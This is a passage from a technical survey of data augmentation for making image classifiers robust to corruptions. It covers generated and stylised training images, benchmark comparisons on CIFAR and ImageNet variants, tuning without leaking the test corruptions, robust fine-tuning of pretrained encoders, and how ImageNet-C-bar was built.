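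Robustness followed a similar pattern. With 3-Augment and CutMix, ForAug raised the base transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 11.2 points, although it imitates none of the corruptions. But it made the small transformer with the strongest pipeline slightly worse on several robustness test sets. ForAug also made most models less dependent on the object's position. When the object was away from the centre, the base transformer's accuracy fell by 23% in relative terms without ForAug and by 17% with it.

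The label is most at risk when the outline cuts off part of the object. In tests on TinyImageNet, accuracy hardly changed when Nauen and colleagues enlarged the outlines, but it fell quickly when they shrank them, so an outline that is slightly too large is better than one that is slightly too small. The method also assumes that the label describes an object that can be moved. This is not true of ImageNet classes such as "seashore" and "valley", where the label describes the background, and it may not be true of medical images, where the diagnosis may depend on the position of a structure.

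Preparing ImageNet takes about 240 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor, roughly twice the compute needed to train one base-sized transformer, and requires 73 gigabytes of extra storage. Later training runs can reuse the same objects and backgrounds, and the pasting lengthens each training step by only about 1%.

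## Combining methods and tuning them without the test corruptions

ForAug's benefit depended on the other augmentations in the pipeline, and the same is true of most methods, so scores from separate papers are a poor guide to which combinations work. In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues compared 15 training set-ups on small images under nearly uniform conditions. In almost all the set-ups, they trained a WideResNet for 300 epochs with cropping, flipping and label smoothing, which moves a little of the label's probability to the other classes.

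### Generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment

The pipeline that Siedel and colleagues propose combines three kinds of variety. In each epoch, the program does the following:

1. It draws about half of the images from the training photographs and half from a pool of a million generated ones. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, made the pool. On TinyImageNet the generated share is 60%.
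2. It gives some of the images the style of one of 1,000 paintings, using AdaIN. Generated images have a higher chance of this than photographs.
3. It applies TrivialAugment, except to generated CIFAR images that already have a new style, because doing both to them lowered clean accuracy.

The epoch stays the same length, so over 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 the network trains on each photograph about 150 times instead of 300, and on each generated image seven or eight times.

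The program also varies the strength of the style, α. If E is the encoder, D the decoder, c the image and s the painting, the result is

$$T(c,s,\alpha)=D\big((1-\alpha)\,E(c)+\alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(E(c),E(s))\big).$$

In the earlier AdaIN example, full stylisation turned a feature value of 6 into 11, so α = 0.5 would give 8.5. Full strength (α = 1) worked best for photographs. For generated images, high α made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images, so the program draws α at random between 0.1 and 1.

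Researchers usually judge generated images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained network converts the real and the generated images into feature vectors, and the FID compares the means μ and covariance matrices C of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}^2=\|\mu-\mu'\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(C+C'-2(CC')^{1/2}\big).$$

A low value means that the network extracts similar features from the two sets. Stylisation replaces feature statistics of this kind, and on CIFAR-10 it raised the FID from 2.5 with no stylised images to 52 when every generated image was stylised. Stylising the images nevertheless made them more useful for training. On CIFAR-100, with 70% generated images, clean accuracy was highest when 40% of those images were stylised and robust accuracy was highest at 50%, although the FID had risen from 3.3 to 9.6 and 13.1 respectively. Training on generated images is therefore a better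 way to choose them than comparing their FID.

### The comparison on one network

The table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy averaged over the 15 standard corruptions. Random erasing blanks out a rectangle, much like Cutout. "Noise" means adding noise from several norms to a random patch, excluding the noise types in the test sets.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Robust | CIFAR-100: clean | Robust | TinyImageNet: clean | Robust |
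|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 94.61 | 71.55 | 77.43 | 48.11 | 61.95 | 24.67 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 96.57 | 74.61 | 82.16 | 53.04 | 68.26 | 30.32 |
| Random erasing and noise | 95.79 | 85.01 | 78.96 | 62.42 | 63.88 | 27.54 |
| AugMix | 95.82 | 86.57 | 78.84 | 62.97 | 62.36 | 36.13 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 95.40 | 88.72 | 76.72 | 63.36 | 62.07 | 36.29 |
| TrivialAugment | 96.83 | 87.10 | 81.85 | 64.99 | 68.01 | 39.64 |
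| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | 96.83 | 91.71 | 81.82 | 71.16 | 69.23 | 40.33 |
| NoisyMix | 96.65 | 92.35 | 81.23 | 72.36 | 67.83 | 40.85 |
| Generated images only added | 95.81 | 72.76 | 80.26 | 51.09 | 73.37 | 33.43 |
| Full pipeline | 96.66 | 91.35 | 82.40 | 71.14 | 73.07 | 49.26 |
| Full pipeline, random erasing and noise | 96.45 | 92.41 | 81.25 | 72.86 | 71.80 | 48.36 |

On the CIFAR sets, the full pipeline is no more robust than TrivialAugment with random erasing and noise, which needs no second network or generated images. Most of the simpler combination's benefit comes from TrivialAugment and the noise, since random erasing alone reached only 72.86% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Three of the 15 test corruptions are also noise, and the group's 2023 study found that noise from most norms overlaps. Training with noise therefore exposes the network to noise similar to the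 test's, even when the exact test types are left out.

On TinyImageNet, the pipeline leads the less compute-intensive combination by 8.9 points in robust accuracy and 3.8 in clean accuracy. The generated images account for the lead in clean accuracy, since style transfer and TrivialAugment reached 68.1% without them. But the diffusion model that made these images was trained on ImageNet, which has more than twice as many photographs per class as TinyImageNet. Some of the gain probably comes from this extra data, which an engineer with a new set of classes may not have.

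The pattern was similar for other networks. On TinyImageNet, DenseNet's robust accuracy was 38.1% with the combination that needs less compute and 50.5% with the pipeline, but on CIFAR-100 the pipeline's gain was only half a point. Siedel and colleagues also trained an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/16 on TinyImageNet for 20 epochs. Its robust accuracy was 54.6% with standard augmentation, 57.7% with the combination that needs less compute and 62.0% with the pipeline. Clean accuracy was between 87.9% and 88.5% in all three cases.

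### Which additions help and which clash

Siedel and colleagues then added more methods to the full pipeline. The table shows the changes they report, in percentage points. Robust accuracy here covers all the corruptions in each test set, including the four extra types on CIFAR.

| Addition | CIFAR-10: clean | Robust | CIFAR-100: clean | Robust | TinyImageNet: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
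| Random erasing and noise | −0.21 | +1.03 | −0.48 | +2.23 | −1.27 | −0.76 |
| Noise in the network's features | +0.08 | +0.40 | −0.33 | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.07 |
| Mixup and CutMix | −0.53 | −0.54 | −1.53 | −2.49 | −2.74 | −2.68 |
| Jensen–Shannon consistency loss | −0.25 | +0.23 | −0.33 | −0.76 | +0.27 | −2.94 |

Mixup and CutMix improved every score when added to standard augmentation but lowered every score when added to the pipeline, possibly because the pipeline already prevents nearly all overfitting and blending the images then only makes the task harder. Mixup also worked poorly with AugMix in the 2019 experiments. The consistency loss is a poor addition here too, because it triples the number of images the network processes and brings no clear gain.

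Generated images help less as the other augmentations get stronger. On CIFAR-100, adding generated images raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points with standard augmentation, but by 0.3 points when training included style transfer and TrivialAugment.

Differences of less than a point mean little in these tables. The full pipeline's robust accuracy on TinyImageNet is 48.0% in one table and 48.8% in another, although the training appears to be the same. Random erasing and noise lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.48 points in the table of additions, but by 1.15 points when calculated from the main comparison.

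### Training time and the 600-epoch runs

On CIFAR-100, an epoch took 18 seconds with standard augmentation, 38 with NoisyMix and 48 with style transfer and TrivialAugment. On TinyImageNet, the times were 33, 89 and 86 seconds. Both methods take 2.1 to 2.7 times as long as the baseline. NoisyMix takes longer because of the images for its consistency loss, and style transfer with TrivialAugment takes longer because of the stylisation.

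Because the pipeline causes so little overfitting, Siedel and colleagues also trained for 600 epochs, using what they considered the best additions for each dataset. Robust accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10, from 73.0% to 74.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 49.3% to 50.2% on TinyImageNet. The final TinyImageNet figure is 50.15% in the paper's table but 50.86% in its abstract. NoisyMix gained less than half a point on each dataset from the longer training. At 48 seconds per epoch, the 600-epoch CIFAR-100 run takes about eight hours, compared with an hour and a half for 300 epochs of standard augmentation.

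Each result is the best of three runs, chosen by the average of clean and robust accuracy. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This affects most rows of the comparison about equally, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

The ranking is less certain to hold for larger images. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), PixMix raised clean accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 2.6 on ImageNet. RandAugment also raised it by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.6 on ImageNet. The weak CIFAR-10 baseline of 90.3% exaggerates the gains, but the losses on ImageNet are reason enough to repeat any comparison at the intended image size.

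### Recipes at ImageNet scale

*Suppress and Diversify* compares training methods on the full ImageNet with ResNet-50. Its 600-epoch recipe, from PyTorch, combines TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix, random erasing, label smoothing and parameter averaging. The other rows use 90 epochs and add one method each. The last two columns show the effect of the paper's own method, S&D.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Clean accuracy with S&D (%) | mCE with S&D |
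|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 75.7 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| CutMix | 76.9 | 76.9 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 67.7 |
| 600-epoch recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 79.5 | 61.5 |

TrivialAugment beats AugMix here, as it did on the small images. The AugMix score is much worse than the 65.3 of the downloadable network, which was trained for twice as long and with the consistency loss. The 600-epoch recipe has a similar mCE to that network and about three points more clean accuracy, so it is a sensible starting point for a new ImageNet classifier. PRIME had a lower mCE, 57.5, with 77.0% clean accuracy in tests by Modas and colleagues. The 600-epoch recipe includes Mixup and CutMix, but no run leaves them out, so we can't tell whether they help.

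S&D does not alter the training images. It replaces filters in the first layer of the network, on the principle that a good filter gives similar outputs for an image and its corrupted copy. Early in training, the program scores the current set of K filters at five points between epochs:

$$S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(z_k,\hat z_k)+\sigma(n/5).$$

Here z and ẑ are a filter's outputs for clean and altered images, R measures their similarity, and σ grows with the step number n, which favours later sets of filters. The program keeps the best-scoring set and replaces its less stable half with copies of the other half, after shuffling the copies' channels and flipping or transposing them. The first layer then stays fixed for the rest of training. The procedure adds about 0.01% to the time of an epoch.

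S&D lowers mCE by 2.6 to 5.0 points in the table, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points. The drop in mCE is weaker evidence of general robustness than it appears, because the altered images used to choose the filters have changed contrast and added noise, and ImageNet-C tests both. With solarized images, S&D raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 0.9 points instead of 2.0. On ImageNet-C-bar, it made the networks trained with AugMix and TrivialAugment slightly worse. With the 600-epoch recipe, the corruption error fell from 68 to 57 for Gaussian noise and from 81 to 55 for pixelation, but it rose from 49 to 53 for fog and also increased for snow and brightness. Noise training has much the same trade-off.

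An addition that takes less computation is an occasional epoch of noisy images. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) train on noise for one epoch after every five clean ones. They scale each noisy update to 0.4 times the typical size of the last clean updates, so that the change of images doesn't disrupt training. Adding impulse noise this way to AugMix on ImageNet lowered ResNet-50's clean error by 0.5 points and its mCE by 1.2, averaged over five runs. With the noise corruptions excluded, mCE fell by 1.3, so the gain was not confined to noise. For a vision transformer, Gaussian noise worked better, lowering mCE by 1.6. These differences are more informative than the absolute scores, because the standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 89 in these experiments, far above the 76.7 in other work.

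### What happens when the test corruptions guide the tuning

If an engineer tries 20 settings and keeps the one with the best ImageNet-C score, the 15 corruptions have influenced the classifier even though it never trained on them. The score then measures how well the chosen setting suits those corruptions. According to Kireev and colleagues, many earlier papers chose their settings this way.

In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of validation images matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, Mixup, small adversarial changes, label smoothing and reweighting of difficult examples, separately and in combination. They divided 19 corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital groups, and tested on one group at a time. The table shows the average error in percent at severity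 3, where standard training gives 25.1%.

| Images used to choose the settings | Best single method | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| The other three groups of corruptions | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| The tested group itself | 14.0 | 12.2 |

Tuning on the tested group made the combinations look 2.6 points better than tuning on the other groups did, which is more than the 1.9 points gained by combining methods. The tuning and test images were different, so keeping the images separate is not enough to prevent this inflation.

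Tuning on clean validation images led to settings hardly better than standard training, so these images are not a good substitute for the test corruptions. Adversarial changes alone, with settings chosen on clean images, had an error of 19.5%, but selecting methods by clean accuracy usually left them out. Tuning on corruptions from other groups gave most of the benefit without using the test corruptions. Hanselle and colleagues also found no further improvement from combining more than three methods.

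### A tuning procedure

1. The engineer sets the test images aside and takes validation images from the training set. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) describes a split with 5,000 validation images for CIFAR-10 and 50 per class for TinyImageNet. Any image generator should train without the validation images too. Siedel and colleagues used a generator that had seen theirs, and they warn that this inflated validation accuracy and made the best share of generated images look too high.

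2. Next come the validation corruptions, which should differ from both the training operations and the final test. The benchmark's four extra types are the usual choice, and *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) uses them to tune every baseline as well as its own method. They are not always different enough. For someone who trains with TrivialAugment and noise, speckle resembles the training noise, saturate repeats a colour operation, and Gaussian blur is close to the defocus blur in the test. Only spatter is fairly independent, so the engineer should write a few more, such as the banding of a faulty sensor.

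3. The rule for choosing between settings should be fixed before the first run. Siedel and colleagues maximise the average of clean and robust accuracy, which treats a point of each as equally valuable. Lopes and colleagues take the most robust setting whose clean accuracy stays above a minimum, which is better when the application has a firm accuracy requirement. They checked that minimum on clean test images, though, and validation images should take their place.

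4. The engineer starts with one strong method. TrivialAugment draws its magnitudes at random, so there is none to set. With RandAugment, the engineer tries a few values of N and M, and with added noise a few values of σ. Each new method has to improve the validation score, and the earlier settings need another check after it joins, because the best values shift. Automatic tuning has a mixed record. Siedel and colleagues let 24 parallel runs adjust the mixing ratios during training, and the resulting schedule was no more robust on CIFAR-100 and worse on TinyImageNet than fixed ratios. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) learns the strength of AugMix during training. Its ResNet-50 has 78.2% clean accuracy and an mCE of 68.2, while the ordinary AugMix network it lists for comparison has 77.5% and 65.3.

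5. If accuracy on the augmented training images is still rising and validation accuracy has not begun to fall, longer training is worth trying. The baseline must then train for just as long.

6. The chosen settings and the baseline then each need several runs with different random seeds. Eight runs of S&D on ResNet-18 had accuracies on ImageNet-C from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of about one point. With that much variation and three runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.8 points, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. The engineer should report the mean and the spread and not the best run.

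7. Before the final test, the engineer looks at each validation corruption separately, along with the accuracy per class. The average alone would not reveal a loss like that of S&D in fog.

8. The final test runs once, with the settings fixed. On TinyImageNet, the corrupted test set uses different photographs from the clean one, so the gap between the two scores is not due to corruption alone. If a disappointing result leads the engineer to change the settings, the corruptions in that test become validation corruptions, and the next final test needs new ones.

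## Augmenting when the model is already pretrained

Many of the results so far come from networks that started from random parameters. Engineers more often download an encoder, which is a network pretrained on a large image collection, and add a new last layer for their own classes. They either train only that layer or fine-tune the network, which means training all its parameters further, usually at a low learning rate. The encoder may already tolerate many corruptions, but fine-tuning can reduce that tolerance. An engineer should therefore compare strong augmentation with changing the encoder less.

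### How robust current encoders are

*DINOv3* compares large encoders by freezing them and training only a linear last layer on ImageNet. The DINO encoders learned from images alone, while the others in the table learned by matching images to text, as CLIP did in 2021. The last column is an error score, probably mCE, so lower is better.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
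| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PE | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |

For comparison, *Suppress and Diversify* gives an mCE of 53.6 and a clean accuracy of 84.0% for ConvNeXt-base, a 2022 convolutional network trained with strong augmentation. Replacing its filters with the S&D method lowers the mCE to 50.7 and clean accuracy to 82.9%.

The large encoders differ from ConvNeXt in size, training data and image resolution, so the comparison does not show what causes their advantage. Part of it may come from having seen the corruptions in training, since Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that image collections from the web already contain the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Clean accuracy is a poor guide for choosing among these encoders. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its corruption score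 is ten points worse.

Because the encoders stayed frozen, these scores cannot show whether fine-tuning with augmentation would improve them. Evidence on that question comes from smaller networks.

### The 2025 study of concurrent shifts

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets from eight datasets. In five of the datasets, each image has several labelled attributes, such as the shape, colour and size of an object. One attribute is the class to predict, and the researchers used the others to create three kinds of shift:

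- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute such as background colour matches the class in 99% of the training images, but is unrelated to it in the test images.
- **Low data drift:** some attribute values are rare in training.
- **Unseen data shift:** some values are missing from training altogether.

Jeon and colleagues assigned a different shift to each attribute, so they could combine up to three shifts in one training set. The other three datasets contain wildlife camera pictures, satellite images and tissue samples, with shifts that arose naturally. These experiments show how augmentation and pretraining interact, but they do not measure performance on ImageNet-C.

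The table gives average accuracy in percent for networks that started from random parameters ("new") and from ImageNet pretraining.

| Network and augmentation | Five controlled datasets: new | Pretrained | Three real datasets: new | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | 69.0 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 68.1 |
| ResNet-18, RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
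| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |

Pretraining reduced the benefit of augmentation on the controlled datasets, where RandAugment raised accuracy by nine points for a network trained from scratch and by four for a pretrained one. On the real datasets, the three methods slightly lowered the accuracy of networks trained from scratch but raised that of pretrained networks by six to nine points. A larger pretrained network can bring a similar gain. ViT-B/16 without these methods was as accurate on the real datasets as ResNet-18 with AutoAugment.

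Jeon and colleagues also tested seven large models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, on zero-shot classification, giving them the class names as text without any training on the task. On the real datasets, the models averaged 32.2%. The best, GPT-4o, reached 45.2%, far below a pretrained ResNet-18 with any of the three augmentation methods. On the controlled datasets, the models averaged 82.3%, and LLaVA-1.5 reached about 88%, more than AutoAugment.

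The large zero-shot models did best where the training data contained a spurious correlation. On those shifts, most of the trained methods scored lower than the zero-shot models, even after pretraining. This is understandable, because if every square in the training set is on an orange background, rotating the pictures leaves the misleading colour in place, whereas the zero-shot models never saw that training set. Their scores varied by up to 37 points depending on the prompt. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

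### Transformers and convolutional networks

Vision transformers have few built-in assumptions about images, so they depend more on varied training data, some of which augmentation can supply. In 2021, Steiner and colleagues reported that augmentation and regularisation, given enough compute, could make a vision transformer as accurate as one trained on about ten times as many images. ForAug also helped new transformers more than convolutional networks.

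Pretraining helps in much the same way as augmentation, and transformers gain more than convolutional networks from both. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, pretraining raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 29 points on the controlled datasets and 20 on the real ones, compared with 19 and 8 for ResNet-18. A pretrained transformer should therefore depend less on augmentation than one trained from scratch.

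Whether augmentation during fine-tuning helps one design more than the other remains unclear, because Jeon and colleagues applied their augmentation methods only to ResNet-18.

### Fine-tuning for a known distortion

Fine-tuning on a single type of corruption may help only with that type. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes six fine-tuned copies of a vision transformer, three trained on blurred images and three on noisy ones, with 10,000 images each. The copies improved on the corruption they were trained on but hardly changed on the other. Their accuracy on clean images also barely changed. Rusak and colleagues, by contrast, made a pretrained ResNet-50 considerably better on several other corruptions by training it on noise. They used the full ImageNet training set and a different kind of network, and either difference could explain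 the disagreement.

If the engineer knows exactly which distortions to expect, training on them can be very effective. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-pretrained transformer on the six artificial distortions in their own benchmark, such as mosaics and stickers. Average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, and accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. They consider this an upper limit because training and testing used the same distortions.

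Ordinary fine-tuning on distorted images uses only the class label as guidance. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, also use the clean version of each image. They make two copies of a pretrained ViT-B/16 from the original DINO family. The first copy, the teacher, stays frozen and processes the clean image. The second, the student, processes a distorted version and learns to produce the same internal features. The loss is

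$$\mathcal{L}=\|h_S-h_T\|_2^2+\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\|h_S^{p}-h_T^{p}\|_2^2+50\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}.$$

Here h is the vector that summarises the whole image, hᵖ is the vector for patch p, and the subscripts S and T stand for student and teacher. The last term penalises differences in how strongly the two networks weight each patch when forming the summary. Like AugMix's consistency loss, this loss rewards similar outputs for different versions of an image, but the teacher is frozen, so its features for clean images are a fixed target.

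The student trains this way for 25 epochs on ImageNet-100, without labels, followed by ordinary fine-tuning on distorted images. The next table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of a network that was only fine-tuned. STL-10 contains images of everyday objects, and Camelyon17 contains images of tissue samples with or without a tumour.

| Distortion | ImageNet-100 | STL-10 | Camelyon17 |
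|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pixels blanked out | 78.3 → 81.9 | 69.5 → 91.0 | 56.2 → 76.0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 82.6 → 84.6 | 80.0 → 92.1 | 55.9 → 65.2 |
| Strong Gaussian blur | 80.1 → 83.9 | 86.2 → 90.4 | 59.7 → 74.8 |

The gains are modest on ImageNet-100 and large on the other two datasets. On Camelyon17, ordinary fine-tuning was not much better than guessing between the two classes. The comparison network apparently did not get the extra epochs on distorted images, so some of the advantage may come from those epochs rather than from the teacher. An older distillation method based on CLIP also did better on the blanked-out ImageNet-100 images, with 83.9%.

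Matching only the summary vector gives between 81.2% and 84.1% on the three ImageNet-100 tests, within a point of the full method, so an engineer can start with that simpler loss. The main limitation is that Alexis and colleagues train a separate encoder for each distortion and test it on the same kind of distortion. The method therefore suits a sensor with one known defect better than a camera whose images may contain fog, blur or noise.

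### Fine-tuning that protects robustness

An encoder that handles varied images well can lose some of that ability when trained on a narrower set. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP models on one task often makes them notably less robust to images from other distributions. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) describes two remedies from 2022.

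The first is LP-FT, which trains the last layer with the encoder frozen and then fine-tunes the whole network. A new last layer starts with random parameters, so if the whole network is fine-tuned from the start, the layer's early errors cause large and partly arbitrary changes to the encoder, which can distort useful features.

The second remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the parameters of the network before and after fine-tuning:

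$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

If one parameter was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after it, α = 0.5 gives 0.25. The result is a single network, so classifying an image takes no longer than before. Trying several values of α requires no further training.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) lists results for a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. Plain fine-tuning gives 81.3% on ImageNet and an average of 59.1% on four shifted test sets, while WiSE-FT gives 81.7% and 64.4%. Gains on the individual shifted sets range from 1.1 to 7.7 points. The two results come from different research groups, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

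Staying close to the pretrained parameters helps only if the pretrained network was good at the task. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) studied Mixout, which temporarily resets a random subset of the parameters to their pretrained values at each training step. They argue that these fixed reference values limit the network on tasks such as iWildCam, the wildlife camera dataset, where zero-shot CLIP performs poorly (Jeon and colleagues measured only 14%). Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' version lets the reference values change gradually during training and consistently did better than Mixout. WiSE-FT probably has a similar weakness, since it also pulls the network back towards its pretrained parameters.

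Fine-tuning does not always reduce robustness when it improves accuracy. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tested seven fine-tuning strategies on six datasets and found that accuracy on shifted data closely followed ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning may reduce robustness most when the pretrained model could already do the task, as CLIP can on ImageNet.

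These comparisons do not separate the effect of augmentation from the effects of averaging or training the last layer first. The methods can be combined, since augmentation changes the images and the other two methods change how the parameters move. But their benefits may overlap, and averaging may undo some of what the network learned from the augmented images.

### What to measure before adding strong augmentation

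Suppose the engineer at the hypothetical recycling plant starts from a pretrained encoder. The engineer first freezes the encoder, trains a new last layer, and measures accuracy on clean validation images and on the validation corruptions. The engineer then fine-tunes the whole network, starting from that last layer and using only cropping and flipping, and averages the parameters from before and after fine-tuning. An augmented run is worthwhile only after these measurements. The table shows invented results in percent.

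| Network | Clean images | Validation corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, new last layer | 89 | 81 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 95 | 77 |
| Plain fine-tuning, averaged | 94 | 83 |
| Augmented fine-tuning | 95 | 84 |
| Augmented fine-tuning, averaged | 94 | 85 |

Plain fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by six points but lowered accuracy under corruption by four. Averaging restored the encoder's lost tolerance without further training. Augmentation appears to add seven points compared with plain fine-tuning, but only two when both networks use averaging. The second comparison is the relevant one, and two points may be within the variation between training runs.

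If the frozen encoder and the plainly fine-tuned network both do badly under corruption, averaging can restore little tolerance, and the engineer should try augmentation first. If one severe, known distortion causes the poor performance, distillation is worth considering. If the best network without strong augmentation scores 94% on clean images and 92% under corruption, augmentation can close a gap of only two points, and the engineer's time is probably better spent finding more realistic test images.

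## Testing on corruptions unlike the training augmentations

Under the rules of ImageNet-C, networks are not trained on the test corruptions, but they can still learn from augmentations that resemble them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that operations with different names can produce similar images. For example, AugMix creates motion blur by averaging shifted copies of an image, and solarizing adds bright pixels, as impulse noise does.

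They first demonstrated the problem in a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained each network on images made by overlaying copies altered by a single operation, and trained none on motion blur. Networks trained on geometric operations, such as shifts, did much better under motion blur than a network with standard augmentation, while those trained on colour operations did no better. A higher benchmark score can therefore mean that a network tolerates many kinds of image damage, or only that some of its training images looked like the test images.

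### Minimal sample distance

Mintun and colleagues measure this resemblance with a network trained only with standard augmentation. Its last hidden layer turns an image x into a feature vector h(x). A transformation t is then represented by the average change it makes to these features over a fixed set of images:

$$g(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big].$$

Let A be a large random sample of transformations from the training family T, and let C be the random versions of one test corruption. The minimal sample distance is the distance from the average corruption to the closest sampled transformation:

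$$d_{\text{MSD}}(T,C)=\min_{a\in A}\Big\|g(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[g(c)\big]\Big\|_2.$$

Suppose each feature vector has two numbers, the average corruption lies at (3, 1), and three sampled transformations lie at (0, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, 0). Their distances from the average corruption are 3.2, 1.0 and 4.1, so the minimal sample distance is 1.0. The average transformation is 2.7 away from the average corruption, so comparing only the averages would miss the one transformation that closely resembles the corruption.

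The minimum is the better choice because a network needs only a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture. The minimal sample distance also stayed low as that share fell, while the distance between averages grew steadily. However, enlarging sample A can lower the minimum but never raise it, so minimal distances are comparable only when the samples are the same size.

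### The experiment with 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues formed every possible subset of the nine operations in AugMix, five geometric and four for colour, which gave 2⁹ = 512 augmentation schemes. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with each scheme and measured its error on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C. To compute the distances, they used 100 images, 100 random versions of each corruption and 100,000 sampled transformations per scheme.

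They then compared the schemes' rankings by distance and by error using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). Including solarizing in a scheme greatly reduced its distance to impulse noise but hardly changed its distance to motion blur, while including sideways shifts greatly reduced the distance to motion blur but hardly changed the distance to impulse noise.

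Distance predicts error poorly for some corruptions. The correlation between the two was only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies so much between ordinary photographs that the features they use to measure distance represent it poorly. For fog, the correlation across the 512 schemes was 0.68, but AutoAugment's distance from fog did not predict its error on fog. A large distance therefore does not prove that a corruption is new to the network.

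A correlation also does not show that the resemblance causes the lower error. To test this more directly, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, in their *Supplemental Material*, drew 100,000 AugMix transformations, sorted them by distance from the test corruptions, and trained networks on fixed subsets. A random subset of about 1,000 worked as well as ordinary AugMix training, which would use about five million. The 100 or so closest transformations lowered the error by about one point, while the most distant ones raised it by about five. All the transformations came from AugMix, so the choice of operations cannot explain the difference.

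### How ImageNet-C-bar was built

If part of the gain on ImageNet-C comes from training augmentations that resemble its corruptions, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions based on image filters and noise patterns available online. They generated 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten corruptions at five severities, and required a standard network's average error on them to be within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. Without this requirement, the search would probably have picked the most severe corruptions, because those change the features most.

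The distance of a candidate set S from ImageNet-C is

$$d(S)=\mathbb{E}_{c\in S}\Big[\min_{c'\in\text{ImageNet-C}}\big\|\bar g(c)-\bar g(c')\big\|_2\Big],$$

where ḡ is the average feature change for a corruption at one severity. The minimum means that a new corruption counts as distant only if it is far from every corruption in ImageNet-C. The ten corruptions that contributed most to this distance became ImageNet-C-bar. The same procedure produced CIFAR-10-C-bar, which shares five corruptions with the ImageNet version. Mintun and colleagues fixed the procedure before they looked at the results of any augmentation method, so they did not pick corruptions on which particular methods fail.

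### How much of the gain carries over

The next table gives ResNet-50's average error in percent, not divided by AlexNet's errors. The share that carries over is the reduction in error on ImageNet-C-bar divided by the reduction on ImageNet-C.

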